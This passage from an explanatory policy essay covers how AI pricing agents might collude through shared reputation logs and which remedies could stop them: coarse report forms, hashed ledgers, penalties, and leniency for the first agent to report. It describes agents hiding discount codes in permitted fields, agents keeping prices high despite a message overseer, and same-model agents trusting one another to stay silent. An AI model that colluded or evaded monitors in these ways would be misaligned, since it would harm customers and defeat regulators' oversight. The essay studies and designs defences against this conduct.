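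Agents could still hide prices in the permitted fields. If the form lists six faults and accepts any delay from 0 to 30 days, it allows 6 × 31 = 186 different reports, enough to give every discount from 1 to 100 per cent its own code. Asking only whether a delivery was more than a week late would reduce the number of possible reports to 12. Checking answers against delivery records would make codes even harder to use.

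A payment record could prove that a transaction took place. Shop B then couldn't report Shop D's $68 sale, because it was neither the buyer nor the seller. The form should not require both sides to sign a receipt, because a cheat would refuse to sign. Requiring proof also makes fake ratings more expensive. If a marketplace charges a 10 per cent fee, a seller that buys its own $80 headphones pays $8 for each fake rating, compared with less than a third of a cent on the blockchain Base.

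Verified payment records can also help a cartel, because a log that displayed them would expose discounts more convincingly than gossip does. The Justice Department considers an information exchange riskier if competitors trust its accuracy, and Agri Stats audited the data it received. The operator should check that a payment took place without storing or publishing the amount. Otherwise it would collect a pool of competitors' prices like RealPage's.

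Delaying reports works badly for fraud. If a dishonest shop takes five prepaid $80 orders a day, a 45-day delay lets it collect $18,000 before the first warning appears. Delay may not stop a cartel either. In the earlier example of headphones that the manufacturer might discontinue, a cartel of four shops must learn of a discount within five weeks, so a 45-day delay would defeat it. A cartel of two has 13 weeks and would survive. It is better to leave prices out of the reports and publish fraud warnings at once. A delay makes more sense for information that reveals a rival's current capacity, such as a run of late deliveries.

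Buyers should be able to read warnings about sellers as soon as other sellers can, and without having to contribute data. Each customer should be able to read only their own customer record, because opening these records to everyone would expose people's debts.

The form should have no "do not serve" box, and the operator should not combine entries into a list of businesses to avoid. RealPage's settlement bans rewards for following recommendations, which suggests that a shop's own rating should not depend on whether it shuns a badly rated seller. Otherwise, Shop B's rating could fall because it continued to swap stock with Shop D.

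A right of reply also works best with fixed answers, such as "refunded" or "delivered, with proof", because a shop could use free text to announce in its defence that it never gives discounts. Replies can do harm even without mentioning prices. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, letting donors report on their own behaviour damaged cooperation with several models because donors lied. The operator should therefore check the proof before showing a reply beside the complaint.

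Keeping every entry helps investigators but gives rivals' agents years of data for predicting a shop's behaviour. The operator could keep a full archive for auditors and authorities while letting trading agents read only recent entries. If a customer has an entry corrected, agents should see the corrected version. Data-protection law may require the operator to delete some personal data from the archive.

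### A ledger that rivals can read

On a public blockchain, customers and authorities can inspect every entry and see whether anyone has changed it. Shop D's rivals can do the same, and their agents will probably look more often than shoppers do. The Danish concrete case shows that customers may lose more from this openness than they gain.

Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the campaign group American Economic Liberties Project, objects that the Agri Stats settlement does not restrict public data. In Agri-Pulse's *Proposed settlement would limit Agri Stats reporting*, he says this gives processors an incentive to "work around the prohibition in the settlement by sharing more data publicly". The same objection applies to any rule that bans private exchanges of discounts but lets agents post them on a blockchain.

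Rules for agents also need to define "public." Under RealPage's settlement, a rent is public if a landlord quotes it to "any natural person" who reasonably appears to be a prospective tenant. A software agent isn't a natural person, so it is unclear whether a private quote to a buying agent would count. If it did, Shop B's agent could pose as a shopper, get Shop D's discounts and share them as public information.

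A ledger can prove that an entry is unaltered without revealing its contents. The operator would keep the reports private and publish a hash of each one, which is a short code computed from the text. Any change to the report produces a different code. An authority that obtained the reports could recompute the codes and compare them with the public ones. Before hashing, the operator must add a secret random number to each report. Otherwise, since there are only 186 possible reports about a seller, a rival could compute all 186 codes and see which one matched.

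This method doesn't show that the reports are true or that the operator recorded every one. Giving each reporter a receipt would help expose missing entries. A buyer's agent about to pay Shop D could ask the operator for verified complaints about that shop. Rivals posing as buyers could ask too, but they would learn little about prices if the form never collected them.

### Why removing one shop can backfire

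Restricting access to shared data can also backfire. Australia's competition authority sued Informed Sources, a service that let petrol chains follow one another's prices almost in real time. Under the settlement, Coles Express left the service, while the other chains stayed and agreed that motorists could have the data too. Byrne and colleagues found that margins rose after Coles Express lost access.

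The commitment that Byrne and colleagues describe works because a retailer that can't follow its rivals' prices won't respond quickly when those prices change, so the rivals can treat its price as fixed. If that price is high, the rivals have less reason to set low prices themselves.

Suppose two petrol stations each sell 12 − 2m + n units, where m is the station's own margin in cents and n is its rival's. If both choose at the same time, each earns the most by setting m = (12 + n)/4, so both settle on 4 cents. If one station has to choose first and can't change its margin afterwards, it knows that the other will respond with a margin of 3 + m/4. Its profit is then m(15 − 1.75m), which is highest at about 4.29 cents, and the other station chooses about 4.07 cents. Both stations earn more than when they chose at the same time, and motorists pay more.

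Prices fell instead when whole industries lost Agri Stats' reports. Marc Rysman, the government's economic expert, estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 per cent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 per cent after processors stopped taking part. Bacon prices rose by over 20 per cent after Agri Stats began reporting on bacon and fell by about 8.6 per cent after it stopped. The case settled before Rysman's estimates were tested at trial, and petrol and meat are different markets. Still, the contrast suggests that an authority should end a harmful exchange for all its members at once.

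In the headphone example, then, leaving the log may protect Shop B legally without making headphones any cheaper. A court that wanted to help customers would order all four shops to remove prices from the log. Expelling only Shop D would be a particularly poor remedy, because its rivals could keep reporting its discounts to one another.

### Penalties that agents can feel

Some proposals are meant to change how agents behave instead of what they can read. Alongside the prompt warning and the random extra seller mentioned earlier, Garra tested a financial penalty on pairs of agents that could see each other's prices but not exchange messages.

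The penalty worked like damages that build up over time. Whenever an agent charged more than the competitive price, the program added the overcharge to a running total, X. It also estimated the chance φ that an authority would notice, which rose with the average price in the market. The program then showed the agent its profit minus φX, without telling it about the penalty. For example, an agent with a profit of 30, a total of 40 and a 5 per cent chance of detection would see a profit of 28.

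In the table, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The last row uses benchmarks for a market with the extra seller.

| Control | Prompt stressing profitability | Prompt encouraging undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Penalty | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Random extra seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The penalty brought prices close to the competitive level under the prompt that had caused the problem, while the warning brought them only part of the way there. Under the other prompt, prices were slightly higher with the warning than without it, though this could be chance. Garra ran each combination only seven times, with one model.

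The program also knew the competitive price, which a real authority would have to estimate. If headphones became more expensive to make, a penalty based on last year's costs would punish shops for raising prices to cover the increase. Garra cites research on auditing pricing algorithms but did not test audits. The closest test of message monitoring is by Agrawal and colleagues. Their overseer did little to lower prices once a chief executive was threatening the agents.

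Platforms could also punish agents directly. Idowu and colleagues suggest lowering an agent's trust score, cutting off its communication channels or memory, or excluding it temporarily or permanently. An independent marketplace could impose these penalties after finding evidence of collusion. If the four shops controlled exclusions, they could use them against Shop D.

An agent's owner can escape a penalty by releasing a slightly changed copy under a new name. Idowu and colleagues regard this as an open problem, because nobody has settled how much an agent must change to count as a new one. A marketplace could instead attach penalties to the verified business behind the agent, but it would then have to turn away anyone who can't or won't prove their identity.

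### Rewards for the first agent to report

Competition authorities break up cartels by offering leniency to the first member that confesses. Idowu and colleagues propose a version of this for AI agents, in which a platform grants immunity to the first agent that leaves a collusive arrangement and hands over its logs. Agents that report later would get less leniency.

The offer works by making cartel members distrust one another. Suppose each shop's agent expects to gain $1,000 by staying in a cartel but to pay a $5,000 penalty if another agent reports the cartel first. An agent that reports first pays no penalty but gives up the $1,000. Staying silent is worthwhile only if the chance that someone else reports is below 20 per cent. If each of the three other agents has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent, so the agent should report.

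Agents that run on the same model may trust one another too much for this to work. If each knows that the others will do whatever it does, it can stay silent without risk of being reported, and all four keep their $1,000. Idowu and colleagues also suggest adding agents whose only job is to report collusion, which could restore that risk. The platform would have to pay these agents only for reports it could confirm, or they would profit from accusing innocent shops.

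Idowu and colleagues' proposals have not been tested on reputation channels, where retaliation is a further problem for leniency. If an agent reports other shops, they could give it a bad rating, and the log would spread that rating to everyone the agent might trade with. Reports should therefore go confidentially to someone outside the log. The agent should also alert the shop that owns it, because immunity on a platform does not protect the shop from a competition authority, and only the shop can apply for that protection.
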